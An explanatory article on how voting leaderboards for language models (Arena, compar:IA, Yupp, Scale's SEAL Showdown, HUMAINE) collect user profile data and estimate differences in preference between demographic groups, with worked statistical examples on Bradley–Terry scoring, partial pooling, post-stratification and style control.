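# Using user profile data to study how preferences for language model answers differ between groups

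## What is recorded about users and about their judgements?

Language models are computer programs that write text in response to a request, or prompt. Several websites show visitors two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use many thousands of these votes to rank the models. Some of the organisations that collect the votes also have details about the voters, such as their age, profession, level of education or country, and occasionally their ethnicity or political leaning. Researchers can combine these details with the votes to study whether nurses and engineers, or 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds, prefer the same models and the same kinds of answers.

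The following record is invented, but its parts are typical. The user is 58, works as a nurse, holds a bachelor's degree and lives in Canada. She asks how to tell her brother that she can't lend him money again. Answer A is a four-line message that she could send as it stands, and answer B is a page of advice under five headings. She votes for A without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the site then shows her both models' names.

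The site stores one entry for the judgement and another for the user, linked by an account number. The judgement entry contains the prompt, both answers, the names of the two models and the vote. Neither entry records the reason for the vote. A nurse may have preferred answer A because it was short, because it sounded like her, or because B was too much to read at the end of a shift. An analyst who later finds that nurses favour answers from the company that made model A will have to work out which of these reasons explains the preference.

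### From votes to scores

These judgements are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two answers, usually without model names, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Some platforms call each comparison a battle. Unlike a mark out of ten, a choice does not depend on how generous the voter is, since one person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine. But a vote records only how the two answers compare, so someone who picks the less bad of two wrong answers leaves the same record as someone delighted with the winner.

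The French government runs a site of this kind, compar:IA, where users can talk with both models for several turns before voting. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of these votes, the data that the French culture ministry had released by July 2026 contained 641,277 conversation turns and roughly 208,000 human reactions. Keeping only the last clear verdict from each French conversation with a clear winner left 137,293 votes, so a ranking of this sort omits much of what users record. Not all the pairs were random. In 19% of the decisive votes, users had chosen the two models themselves, so these results depend partly on which users chose each model. In another 8%, the site had deliberately paired a large model with a small one.

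Arena, the best-known site of this kind, began at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Users can also choose which two models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are still anonymous count towards the official ranking. Voters who can see the names may favour a famous model because of its name.

Both sites turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each contestant a single strength score. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

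P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp is the exponential function. When the two strengths are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. As a pulls ahead of b the exponential shrinks towards zero, and the probability climbs towards 1 without reaching it. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. Read backwards, the formula turns a win rate into a difference in strength: a − b is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. To fit the model, a computer searches for the set of scores that makes all the recorded votes, taken together, as probable as possible.

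Strengths in this form are small, awkward numbers, so platforms usually multiply them by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and add a constant. The result is called an Elo score, after the rating system for chess players. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and A's lead is 400 times the base-ten logarithm of 1.5, or about 70 points. That lead may look more dramatic on a leaderboard than it is, since voters still preferred B's answer in 40% of the comparisons.

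A single scale also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds of 1.5 for each pair multiply to 2.25, so the model predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time. This is useful when there are a hundred models and few votes for most pairs. However, it assumes that the odds multiply in this way, which fails if people prefer A to B for one quality and B to C for another.

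The basic formula does not account for ties. Analysts can drop them, as *What Wins a Vote?* does, count each tie as half a win for each side, or add a term for how readily people declare a tie.

More important here, each model gets a single strength that applies to every voter. If 80% of lawyers and only 40% of nurses prefer A to B, and the two groups cast equally many votes, A wins 60% of the time in the pooled data and leads by 70 points. But it leads by about 240 among the lawyers and trails by 70 among the nurses, so the pooled lead describes neither group. If twice as many lawyers as nurses vote next month, the pooled lead will rise to about 120 even though nobody has changed their mind. *compar:IA* (2026), the French team's paper on the project, acknowledges that the prompts, the user population and the users' choice to take part all influence the ranking, and calls its positions "indicative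 rather than definitive". Going beyond that warning requires knowing who the voters are.

### Where profile data come from

Profile data are facts about a user, such as age, profession or education. The simplest way to get them is to ask at sign-up, but the platform then usually has no way to check the answers. People in a hurry pick the first option on the menu, people who care about their privacy invent an answer, and people who change jobs rarely update the form. The menu also loses information, since a retired engineer who now teaches must choose one option. A person who uses two accounts can also end up with two profiles. For example, Yupp, a ranking site that paid its users, required a Google account, and the technology site Make Tech Easier advised readers who did not want to use their main one to set up a second.

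Scale AI, which supplies model developers with training data and evaluations, can draw on freelance contributors who apply for work with a résumé, which people are less likely to fill in carelessly. In September 2025 it opened SEAL Showdown, a ranking that shows results by region, profession and age group. The votes came from contributors in more than 100 countries, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). The company did not pay for the votes but gave contributors free access to expensive models. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) linked more than 100,000 of these comparisons to the voters' professions, and they report that profession is related to which models people prefer.

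Applicants sometimes exaggerate on their résumés, which show only the job they held when they applied. A person or a program must then sort job titles into categories, which is easy for "dentist" but very hard for "consultant". Age often has to be inferred from the dates of a degree, and ethnicity and politics are usually missing. Lawyers who take freelance work from an AI data company may also well differ from other lawyers in ways that affect their votes, such as how much practice they have with chatbots.

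Survey panels give researchers more control over who takes part. A panel company keeps a list of people willing to join studies, along with their answers to background questions, so it can invite a set number from each group. Prolific, which runs such a panel, did this for HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain held conversations with 28 models. The groups were defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and the study found that preferences differed most by age. Two academic datasets, PRISM (2024) and Community Alignment (released by Meta researchers in 2025), also pair people's judgements of answers with survey answers about themselves.

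Panel members, too, report on themselves, perhaps years before the study, and they have a reason to adjust their answers if they learn which ones qualify them for paid work. Categories are also hard to compare across countries, since a British "conservative" and an American one are not obviously the same group. Filling a quota of people over 65 ensures the right number of them, but they may not be typical. Those who take online surveys for money are probably more at ease with computers than most people their age.

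### Yupp's market for votes

Yupp tried to build a business on records that link votes to user profiles. Pankaj Gupta, who had run engineering teams at Google Pay and Coinbase, founded it with Gilad Mishne, formerly of Google. It opened to the public on 13 June 2025 with $33 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, led the investment.

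On Yupp, a user typed a prompt, saw two or more answers from a pool of over 500 models, chose one and gave reasons. Yupp used the choices to compute a ranking called the VIBE score ("Vibe Intelligence Benchmark"), which visitors could filter by facts voters gave about themselves. According to Make Tech Easier, Yupp asked for these facts in a short profile form that appeared after the first prompt, rather than at sign-up, and presented the form as a way to personalise the service.

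Personalisation complicates the data. When users asked for more answers, Yupp suggested models based on both the prompt and the user's profile. If profiles influence which models people see, two groups may be comparing different sets of models, so a difference in win rates between the groups may not reflect a difference in preferences. Drawing every pair at random would remove this problem, but a company that wants its users to return has reasons to personalise the selection.

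Users earned credits for giving feedback, and could spend them on more prompts or exchange them for money at 1,000 credits to the dollar. Amanda Caswell tried the site for the Tom's Guide article *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*. She received a digital scratch card after each round, usually worth between 0 and 250 credits. She made $6 in about half an hour, though she put the usual return at $1 to $5 an hour. SiliconANGLE had reported at the launch that better feedback would earn more, but Caswell found that she earned more when she ticked more of the feedback options, and she warned that two equally useful pieces of feedback might earn very different amounts.

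Payment broadens the range of voters by attracting people who would never compare chatbots for fun. It also gives them a reason to vote fast and tick many boxes, whether or not they have read both answers to the end. Yupp capped payouts at $10 a day and $50 a month. That is a small sum for most Americans, but it might be a good reason to take part in a country where wages are far lower, so the strength of the incentive would vary between the groups an analyst wants to compare.

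The money to pay Yupp's users was to come from companies that make models. a16z crypto's *Investing in Yupp* describes each user's choice as a digitally signed "packet" of preference data, useful both for evaluating models and for post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a trained model towards answers that people like. According to Tom's Guide, Yupp funded its payments to users by selling their anonymised feedback to AI companies. Yupp also used a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards, to assure buyers that nobody had tampered with the records. Such a ledger can show which vote an account cast, but it can't verify what the account's owner said about their age or occupation.

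Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users and several AI developers who paid for access, according to Failory, a newsletter about start-ups, but it announced on 31 March 2026 that it would close. Gupta gave the lack of a strong fit between product and market as the reason, according to Telecom Live's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*, and the company returned its remaining money to investors. Failory reports that the founders also said work was moving towards agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools and memory, and that choosing between two written answers matters less to someone who wants a task done. Users had until 15 April to download their own data.

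### Arena sorts prompts

Arena publishes occupational rankings that group votes by the subject of the prompt, not by the voter's job. Its help pages describe them as rankings "based on prompts associated with specific professions". They look much like Yupp's filters, because a visitor can choose a profession from a list and see the order of the models change. But Arena's legal ranking can include a student's vote on a question about a clause in a lease, and it leaves out a lawyer's vote on a request for a soup recipe.

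For someone choosing a model to draft contracts, a ranking based on legal prompts may be more useful than one based on lawyers' votes, since it concerns the task at hand. But it can't show whether lawyers judge answers differently from other people. A model may do well on legal prompts because lawyers prefer its answers, because the many non-lawyers with legal problems prefer them, or because its answers are legally accurate. A ranking by voters' professions also reflects the questions each profession asks, since lawyers ask more legal questions than nurses do. Separating the effect of the person from that of the question requires knowing both the voter's profession and the prompt's topic for each vote.

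Arena's public data record users' judgements but not demographic facts about the users. The company releases some of its votes, each with the text of the prompt, the two models and the outcome. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used one such release, about 136,000 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, to study how rankings differ between groups. Because the release had no demographic data, the study grouped votes by the language of the prompt and compared English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Language can stand in for demographic data for some purposes, but a prompt in English may come from Nigeria, India or the United States.

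It is harder to establish whether Arena itself knows more. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists age, date of birth, city, country, postal code, interests and "biographical details" among the facts that users may provide. It does not name profession or education, although biographical details could include either. Arena also reserves the right to use such facts for research and to combine them with information from data providers and social networks. However, a privacy policy sets out what a company may collect and is weak evidence of what it does collect, particularly here, since the same policy allows for users who have no account. Arena states that it does not intentionally collect sensitive personal information, and it asks European users not to submit facts about their racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religion. Under its present policy, Arena could perhaps publish a ranking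 by voters' age or country, but hardly one by their politics.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, the paper on the HUMAINE study, came with the complete dataset, so anyone can reanalyse it. The PRISM and Community Alignment data are also public. Readers who have only a ranking can see that two groups differ but cannot test why.

| Platform or dataset | Attributes recorded | Source of the attributes | Public access |
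|---|---|---|---|
| Yupp | Age and other facts from a short profile | Users' statements at sign-up | Filterable ranking until the site closed in 2026 |
| Scale Showdown | Region, profession, age group and others | Contributor records, including résumés | Rankings by group |
| HUMAINE | Age, ethnicity, politics, country and others | Survey panel | Full dataset and ranking |
| PRISM | Age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, country and others | Participant survey | Full dataset |
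| Community Alignment | Age, gender, education, ethnicity, politics, country | Participant survey | Full dataset |
| Arena | Possibly age, location and biographical details | Users' statements, possibly outside data | Some votes, without profile data |

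## How are differences between groups estimated?

Suppose that 200 younger and 200 older users of a comparison site each vote once between models A and B, with no ties. The younger users choose A 120 times (60%) and the older users choose it 90 times (45%). A therefore leads by about 70 Elo points among the younger users and trails by about 35 among the older ones. Its average lead across the two groups is about 18 points. Each group's result differs from that average by about 53 points, and this difference is called a group effect.

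The votes also suggest a preference reversal, in which one group prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. A reversal is harder to establish than a difference in how strongly groups prefer the same model, but it matters more to someone choosing a model, because the better choice then depends on who will use it.

### A separate ranking for each group

The simplest method is to fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group's votes. This requires no assumption about how similar the groups are, but each group must have enough votes to support its own ranking.

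Whether 200 votes are enough depends on the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would typically vary if the site repeated the exercise with new voters. For the difference between two win rates it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the win rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes. In the example this comes to 4.9 percentage points, so the gap of 15 points is about 3 standard errors. If the groups really had the same preference, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 400 tries. With 50 votes per group, the same gap is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one as large about once in eight tries.

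These 200 votes per group are enough to show that the groups differ, but not enough to show that they prefer different models. If older users had no preference between A and B, a split at least as uneven as 90 to 110 would still occur nearly one time in five.

Real rankings spread their votes over many more pairs. The 28 models in HUMAINE, the survey-panel study of American and British users, form 378 pairs. Each of its 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, an average of five to seven votes per pair. The Bradley–Terry model gets more information from these votes by also comparing models through shared opponents, but this works only if the comparisons within a group link all the models together. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistical literature, points out that comparisons can't show how two sets of items relate if no item appears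 in both. An item that wins every comparison is also a problem, because its estimated score is infinite.

Scores from separate rankings are also easy to misread. Since only differences in strength matter, each ranking needs an arbitrary fixed point. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) sets Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 and measures the other models from there. If model B were fixed at 1,000 in the example, A would score 1,070 among younger users and 965 among older ones, and it would look as if age had changed people's opinion of A. If A were fixed at 1,000 instead, B would score 930 and 1,035, and it would look as if age had changed their opinion of B. Both sets of scores come from the same votes, so the votes can't be used to tell which description is right.

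A model's rank can differ between groups just because the groups differ in size. Scale AI ranks each model at one plus the number of competitors that clearly beat it, meaning that their margins of error don't overlap with its own. Margins of error are wider in a small group, so fewer models clearly beat each other and more of them share the top ranks. A model could therefore rank third among all users and first among lawyers simply because few lawyers voted.

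Comparing real groups with groups formed at random helps check whether small samples alone could explain the differences between the real groups. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) fitted separate rankings to votes split by language and task, and others to votes split at random or by hour of the day. The rankings by language and task had many more lopsided matchups, with predicted win rates near 0% or 100%, so small samples alone are unlikely to explain them. The same check would work for age or profession.

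To compare voters by age, the analyst also has to choose where to divide the groups. Cattelan describes a method, developed by Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, that uses the data to choose the dividing line. It tests whether the models' strengths change with a characteristic of the voters, such as age, splits the voters at the age where the strengths change most, and then repeats the test within each group. With enough votes, it can keep splitting until the groups reflect noise, so the analyst has to set a minimum group size and a strict threshold for the test.

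### One regression with group-by-model terms

Instead of fitting a ranking to each pile, an analyst can fit one regression to all the votes. For a voter in group g, it sets

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + (a_g − b_g)

where a and b are the average strengths of the two models and a_g and b_g are the group effects. In the example, a − b is about 0.10, and the second bracket is about +0.30 for younger users and −0.30 for older ones.

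The voter's age has no term of its own because if older people liked every answer more, both language models' scores would rise equally and the difference between them would not change. Cattelan notes that a characteristic like age can enter a paired-comparison model only if it interacts with the items compared. Each characteristic therefore needs a separate coefficient for each language model. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which describes software for these analyses, counts K × N coefficients for K characteristics and N items, so ten characteristics and 28 language models would need 280.

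With age group as the only characteristic, this regression gives the same scores as separate rankings. It becomes more useful when the analyst adds other characteristics. If older users on a site are more often lawyers, for example, a ranking by age partly reflects profession. This distortion, called confounding, arises when groups differ in something else that also affects their votes. A regression with terms for both age and profession can separate the two if the data contain enough young lawyers and enough older people in other jobs. The regression can't correct for characteristics that the site didn't record.

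The regression can also test whether the groups differ at all. A fitted model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the votes people cast. Extra terms can never lower the best achievable likelihood, so a likelihood-ratio test checks whether they raise it by more than chance would. The test statistic is twice the difference between the natural logarithms of the likelihoods with and without the extra terms. In the example, a single win rate of 52.5% for everyone gives a log-likelihood of −276.8, and separate rates of 60% and 45% give −272.2. Twice the difference, before rounding, is 9.1. With one extra term, chance would produce a statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time and above 9.1 about 0.3% of the time. With 50 votes per group, the statistic is 2.3, which is below 3.84.

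Even when the groups are identical, each extra term adds about 1 to the statistic on average, so a large value means little unless the reader knows how many terms were added. Gu and colleagues tested profession with 209 extra terms and got a statistic well above 209. They do not list the terms, but 209 is 11 times 19, the number needed to compare 11 professions with a twelfth across 20 models.

A significant result shows only that some difference exists somewhere. *What Wins a Vote?*, the analysis of French votes, ran a related test of whether combinations of formatting features, such as bold text together with headings, improved the predictions of a model that already included each feature separately. The ten extra terms produced a statistic of 60.6, a value that would almost never occur by chance, yet the larger model was no better at identifying which answer had won. With 137,113 votes,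 even a negligible effect can pass the test. An analyst should therefore report the size of the group effects, in Elo points or win rates, alongside the test.

The test also treats every vote as independent. If 20 younger people had cast ten votes each, those 200 votes would contain less information about younger people in general than votes from 200 different people, and the test would overstate the evidence that the groups differ.

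### Partial pooling

Neither method adjusts for how few votes a group has. Small groups have the noisiest estimates, so they tend to produce the most extreme results, and the group that appears to dislike a model most will often be one with very few votes. Ignoring the groups would remove this noise, but it would also remove any real differences between them.

Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates the group effects together and draws the estimates from small groups towards the average. It uses a hierarchical model, a statistical model with two levels. At the lower level, votes depend on the group effects. At the upper level, the group effects themselves come from a common bell-shaped distribution, centred on zero, with a standard deviation usually written τ (the Greek letter tau). A small τ means that groups mostly agree. If each group's score has a standard error of s, the estimate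 is roughly

pooled group effect = raw group effect × τ² / (τ² + s²)

If s is small compared with τ, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the group's raw effect, but as s grows, the estimate shrinks towards zero.

In the example, each group's lead has a standard error of about 25 Elo points with 200 votes and about 50 with 50 votes. If τ is 30 points, the fraction is 0.59 with 200 votes and 0.27 with 50. A's estimated lead over B then changes as follows:

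| Method | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings | +70 | −35 |
| Partial pooling, 200 votes per group | +49 | −13 |
| Partial pooling, 50 votes per group | +32 | +4 |

With 50 votes per group, the reversal disappears, and the best guess is that both groups prefer A. This does not establish that older users prefer A, because the votes are too few to outweigh the assumption that groups seldom differ by much. A larger τ would have preserved the reversal.

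That makes τ important, but votes from two groups on one pair of models provide almost no information about it. A study with many groups and many models can estimate τ better. If each of HUMAINE's 22 groups has its own effect for each of 28 models, there are 616 effects from which to estimate how much groups typically vary.

Partial pooling does badly when a small group really is unusual. Suppose that blind users strongly prefer a model whose answers work well with a screen reader, but only 40 of them vote. Partial pooling will shrink their estimated preference towards the average, just as it shrinks differences due to chance, and the published ranking will understate it. The method reduces the typical error across all groups but increases the error for a group like this one. Publishing the raw win rate and the number of votes beside each pooled estimate would at least let readers notice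 the problem.

Pooling can also extend to individuals. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) had people compare possible answers to questions about mental healthcare. It used a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model with separate parameters for each person, to reduce the risk of overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones. This requires a record of which votes came from the same person.

### HUMAINE's equations

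*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* sets out a full hierarchical model of this kind. It describes each voter by age, ethnicity and politics. Every language model has a baseline skill θ and an adjustment u for each group, and model A's total adjustment for a particular voter is the sum of three parts:

u_A = u_A(age) + u_A(ethnicity) + u_A(politics)

A's advantage over B for that voter is then

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (1/√3) × (u_A − u_B)

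The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined adjustment on the same scale as a single one, since the sum of three independent adjustments of similar size has a standard deviation √3 times as large. If a voter's politics are unknown, the adjustment for politics is zero. If a voter has two ethnicities on record, the model averages the adjustments for those ethnicities.

The advantage determines the chances of the three possible outcomes:

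P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν, which makes the three add up to 1. The tie parameter ν measures how readily people declare a tie. HUMAINE asked participants for an overall winner and for verdicts on four specific qualities, such as trust and communication style, and each question has its own ν.

If A's advantage and the tie parameter are both 0.2, then e^0.2 is about 1.221, e^(−0.2) is about 0.819, and Z is their sum plus 0.2, or 2.240. A wins with probability 1.221 / 2.240, or about 54.5%, ties about 8.9% of the time, and loses the remaining 36.5%. Excluding ties, A gets about 60% of the votes, as it did among the younger users in the example. An advantage in HUMAINE's equations is half the usual log-odds, so 0.2 corresponds to about 70 Elo points. A's advantage among the older users would be about −0.1.

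The adjustments are partially pooled. For each group and language model, the statistical model draws a raw value from a standard bell curve, subtracts the average over the groups on the same axis (such as age), and multiplies the result by τ. It uses a separate τ for each axis and question. Before the votes are taken into account, τ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/12, which favours small values. At that mean, a typical age adjustment would move one language model by about 14 Elo points. Fitting the statistical model to the votes then raises or lowers τ, and comparing the fitted values shows which axis divides people most.

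These equations have no term for the individual participant or the topic, though both could affect a vote. Participants could take part more than once, so repeated votes from someone who dislikes chatty answers count as separate evidence about that person's groups. Participants also chose their own topics. If older people asked more about their health and A gave better medical answers, A would receive a positive adjustment for older people even if age made no difference to how anyone judged an answer.

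The model also has no adjustments for combinations of attributes. The adjustment for an older conservative is the older adjustment plus the conservative one, so the model can't represent an answer style that appeals to older conservatives but to neither older people nor conservatives in general. Including combinations would require many more adjustments. Three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political groups make 36 combinations in the United States, and Britain, with five political groups, adds 60, for a total of 96. Finally, ν is the same for every group, even though older participants declared more ties.

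### Post-stratification

The model a whole population would prefer depends on the size of each group as well as the group estimates. Suppose model A's win rate against model B is 60% among young voters and 45% among other voters. If 80% of the voters on a platform are young, A's overall win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45%, or 57%. In a population that is 30% young, it would be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45%, or 49.5%, and B would win. The models would tie in a population that is one-third young.

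Post-stratification makes this correction by weighting each group's estimate by the group's share of a target population. Weighting each vote by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample gives the same result. Here a younger user's vote would count 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 times and an older user's 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 times. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies the same formula to people who label data for language systems.

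Large weights make an estimate less precise. If the platform has 400 votes, 320 from younger users and 80 from older ones, the standard error of A's win rate rises from about 2.5 percentage points without weights to about 4.0 with them, because the weighted result depends mostly on the 80 votes from older users. The 49.5% is then indistinguishable from a tie, and it would take about 100,000 votes with the same age mix to place it two standard errors below 50%. On Scale's platform, only 7.4% of users were 55 or older in September 2025, so a ranking weighted to match a typical national population would depend heavily on relatively few users.

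The method also assumes that the older people who vote resemble the older people who don't, which is as doubtful here as it is for survey quotas. It also doesn't correct for an attribute that the analyst left out of the weights.

Then the analyst has to choose which population the weighted sample should match. Any single overall score implies such a choice, even if nobody made it deliberately. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) argues that survey data from AI users should match the population of AI users. Adoption rises with education and falls with age, so weighting such a sample to match all adults would make it resemble people who don't use AI. In the example, if 30% of adults but half of AI users were young, weighting to AI users would give A 52.5% and make it the winner again. The general population is a sensible target for a public service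 that everyone will have to use, while current users are a better target for a company that wants to keep its customers.

HUMAINE uses the census. After fitting the adjustments, it computes each language model's skill in the population as

θ(population) = θ + (1/√3) × (weighted average of age adjustments + weighted average of ethnicity adjustments + weighted average of politics adjustments)

where the weights are the groups' population shares. Because the adjustments simply add up, the calculation needs the share of each age band and each ethnic group but not the share of each combination. That convenience depends on combinations really not mattering. The political weights are more doubtful, since neither the American nor the British census asks about party, and those shares must come from somewhere else.

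HUMAINE then predicts every matchup from the population skills, awarding one point for a win and half a point for a tie. With 28 models, the highest possible score is 27. HUMAINE repeats the calculation for many sets of parameter values that are consistent with the votes to estimate a margin of error for each score and the probability that each model is the best.

### Style control

Even a precise, well-weighted group effect does not explain what a group likes about a language model. Some models usually write long answers, so people who like long answers will tend to vote for them regardless of the models' other strengths. Style control adds features such as answer length and formatting to the ranking model to separate their influence from that of the language model's other qualities.

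Scale AI uses three such features, each measured as the difference between the two answers: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of formatting elements such as headings and lists, and loading time. In simplified form, its regression is

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × formatting difference + γ₃ × loading-time difference

with each γ estimated from the votes. It also includes a term for whether one of the answers came from the model that the user was already talking to, since Scale's comparisons interrupt ongoing conversations.

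Scale's voters strongly favored longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In the September 2025 ranking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote long answers, fell from first place to fourth when Scale controlled for length. OpenAI's o3, which often answered in plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled for formatting. Voters also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale suggests that they may have associated the wait with more careful work, but adds that an unmeasured factor could be responsible.

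Scale describes the purpose of controlling for length and formatting as measuring preferences for models' core capabilities, which assumes that these features are superficial. They are often part of what makes an answer good, since a longer answer may be more complete and a list may be the clearest way to give instructions. *What Wins a Vote?* tested the assumption by comparing French rankings with seven benchmarks of capability, including tests of science and mathematics. Controlling for formatting made the ranking agree slightly less with all seven, although every difference was small enough to be due to chance. There is therefore little basis for treating the controlled ranking as the true one. It measures something different, namely which model people would prefer if the answers looked alike.

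Ordinary style control can also distort comparisons between groups, because it estimates a single γ for length, shared by everyone. Suppose that A and B are equally good, that A usually writes longer answers, and that younger users prefer long answers while older users prefer short ones. Younger users could then choose A 60% of the time and older users 45%, as in the example, even though both groups care only about length. A shared γ captures only the average preference for length. The group-by-model terms absorb the rest, so younger users appear to favor A for reasons other than length.

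The remedy is to let each group have its own γ. This works only if the lengths vary enough that A sometimes writes the shorter answer. In those comparisons, younger users will choose B if they like length and A if they like it for other reasons. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, no number of votes could distinguish the two explanations. In the test by Gu and colleagues, the baseline included style features, but if all 209 extra terms were for professions and models, every profession was treated as having the same taste for length. Some of the apparent differences in preference for models could then be differences in preference for style.

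People's tastes in style vary enough to change which language model suits some of them best. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 115,000 English-language votes from Arena to fit a statistical model in which tastes can differ from person to person. If two answers were equally accurate, as scored by another language model, and one was a standard deviation longer, a typical user would choose the longer one 60% of the time. But an estimated 9% of users prefer shorter answers, and 46% dislike emoji. The researchers then simulated users with these tastes and found which of ten language models suited each one best. Differences in taste for style alone gave 27% of these simulated users a different best model from the average user's. The data contained no profiles, so they don't show whether people who dislike emoji are concentrated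 in particular groups, such as older people or lawyers, or spread evenly across all groups.

Whether to control for style depends on what the ranking is for. If nurses favour a model because its answers are short, a nurse choosing a chatbot should look at the ranking without style control, since short answers are part of what the model offers. A hospital that can instruct any model to keep its answers short would learn more from the ranking with style control.

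## Do age, ethnicity and politics change which models people prefer?

Age probably affects which models people prefer, though not by much, and the evidence for ethnicity and politics is much weaker. Most of that evidence comes from HUMAINE, in which Prolific asked American and British panel members to compare 28 models. In each country, Prolific sorted them into three age bands (18–34, 35–54, and 55 or over) and four ethnic groups. It also sorted Americans into Democrats, Republicans and independents, and Britons by which of five parties they supported. These 22 groups overlap, so a vote from a 60-year-old Asian Republican counts as evidence about three of them.

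### How HUMAINE collected its votes

Each participant saw two unnamed models side by side and could talk to them about anything. Every message went to both models, and participants could vote only after at least three turns. Half of the conversations had six or more turns. The most common subjects were health, sport, technology and cooking. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* justifies using one input box for both models by arguing that separate conversations would diverge and become hard to compare. But a follow-up question usually responds to one of the two answers, so the other model may have to answer a question that doesn't fit what it wrote.

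Participants then answered five questions, choosing one of the models or a tie each time. Four of the questions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated their conversations on 30 aspects. Prolific used factor analysis, a technique that finds questions whose answers rise and fall together, to reduce the 30 to four broad qualities:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- fluidity, or how smoothly the model kept up with the conversation
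- trust, ethics and safety

The fifth question asked for an overall winner.

In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a review of data up to June 2026, a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation in the five answers, so someone who likes a model tends to favour it on all five. The pattern was almost identical for young and old, for each ethnic group and for both countries. This suggests that the groups understood the questions in much the same way, which supports comparing their answers.

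Each of the 22 groups had its own tournament, in which an algorithm chose the pairs of models whose outcome was hardest to predict. Each vote therefore gave more information than it would have with random pairing. But two groups may have compared different pairs, so their raw win rates and tie rates are not directly comparable. The hierarchical model described earlier accounts for this when it estimates the models' strengths.

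The number of participants is uncertain. The paper reports 23,404, and *Prolific in 2025* (Sinha, 2025) reports nearly 27,000 by December 2025. Yet the 2026 review, which has about twice as many votes as the paper, reports only 23,707. The earlier figures may count returning participants more than once, or the review may have left some people out. If many participants returned, their votes provide less information about their groups than the totals suggest.

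### Age moves the rankings most

In this 2025 ranking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A version of DeepSeek's V3 came second. Mistral's Magistral Medium and two versions of xAI's Grok followed, with overlapping margins of error. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable from one another.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* measures how much groups disagree by counting how many places each model's rank within a group is from its overall rank. The average distance was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The gap between two groups can be larger than their average distance from the overall rank. For example, if a model ranks three places above its overall rank among young people and three places below it among old people, the average distance is three places, but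 the two groups rank the model six places apart.

Magistral Medium is the paper's main example. In the United States it ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better as age rose, and came first among older people in both countries. Younger and older Americans therefore ranked the two models in opposite orders, but this doesn't establish that their preferences reversed, because Magistral's lead among younger Americans may have been only a few points.

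These are also the most striking cases among 28 models, and in a comparison that large some will stand out by chance. They are more convincing because both models moved in the same direction in both countries, which had different participants.

*HUMAINE*, Prolific's announcement of the first results, concluded that models were not serving younger and older users equally well. That does not follow, because older people could rank the models differently from younger people and still be just as happy with all of them.

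### How large a shift would chance produce?

Suppose age made no difference and the true strengths of the 28 models were evenly spaced over 300 Elo points, with neighbours about 11 points apart. A separate ranking for a group with 2,200 comparisons would estimate each model's strength with a standard error of about 27 points. That is more than twice the gap between neighbours, so models would often swap places, and the average model would land about two places from its true rank. The average shift would be about one and a half places if the strengths spanned 400 points, and nearly three if they spanned 200.

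A baseline of two places is too high for HUMAINE, which did not fit a separate ranking for each group. It used partial pooling, which would keep each age group's ranking close to the overall one if age made no difference. The right baseline is therefore below two places, but the paper does not give it. Measured against two places, the shifts for politics and ethnicity are no larger than chance could produce, and the shift for age is not far above that level.

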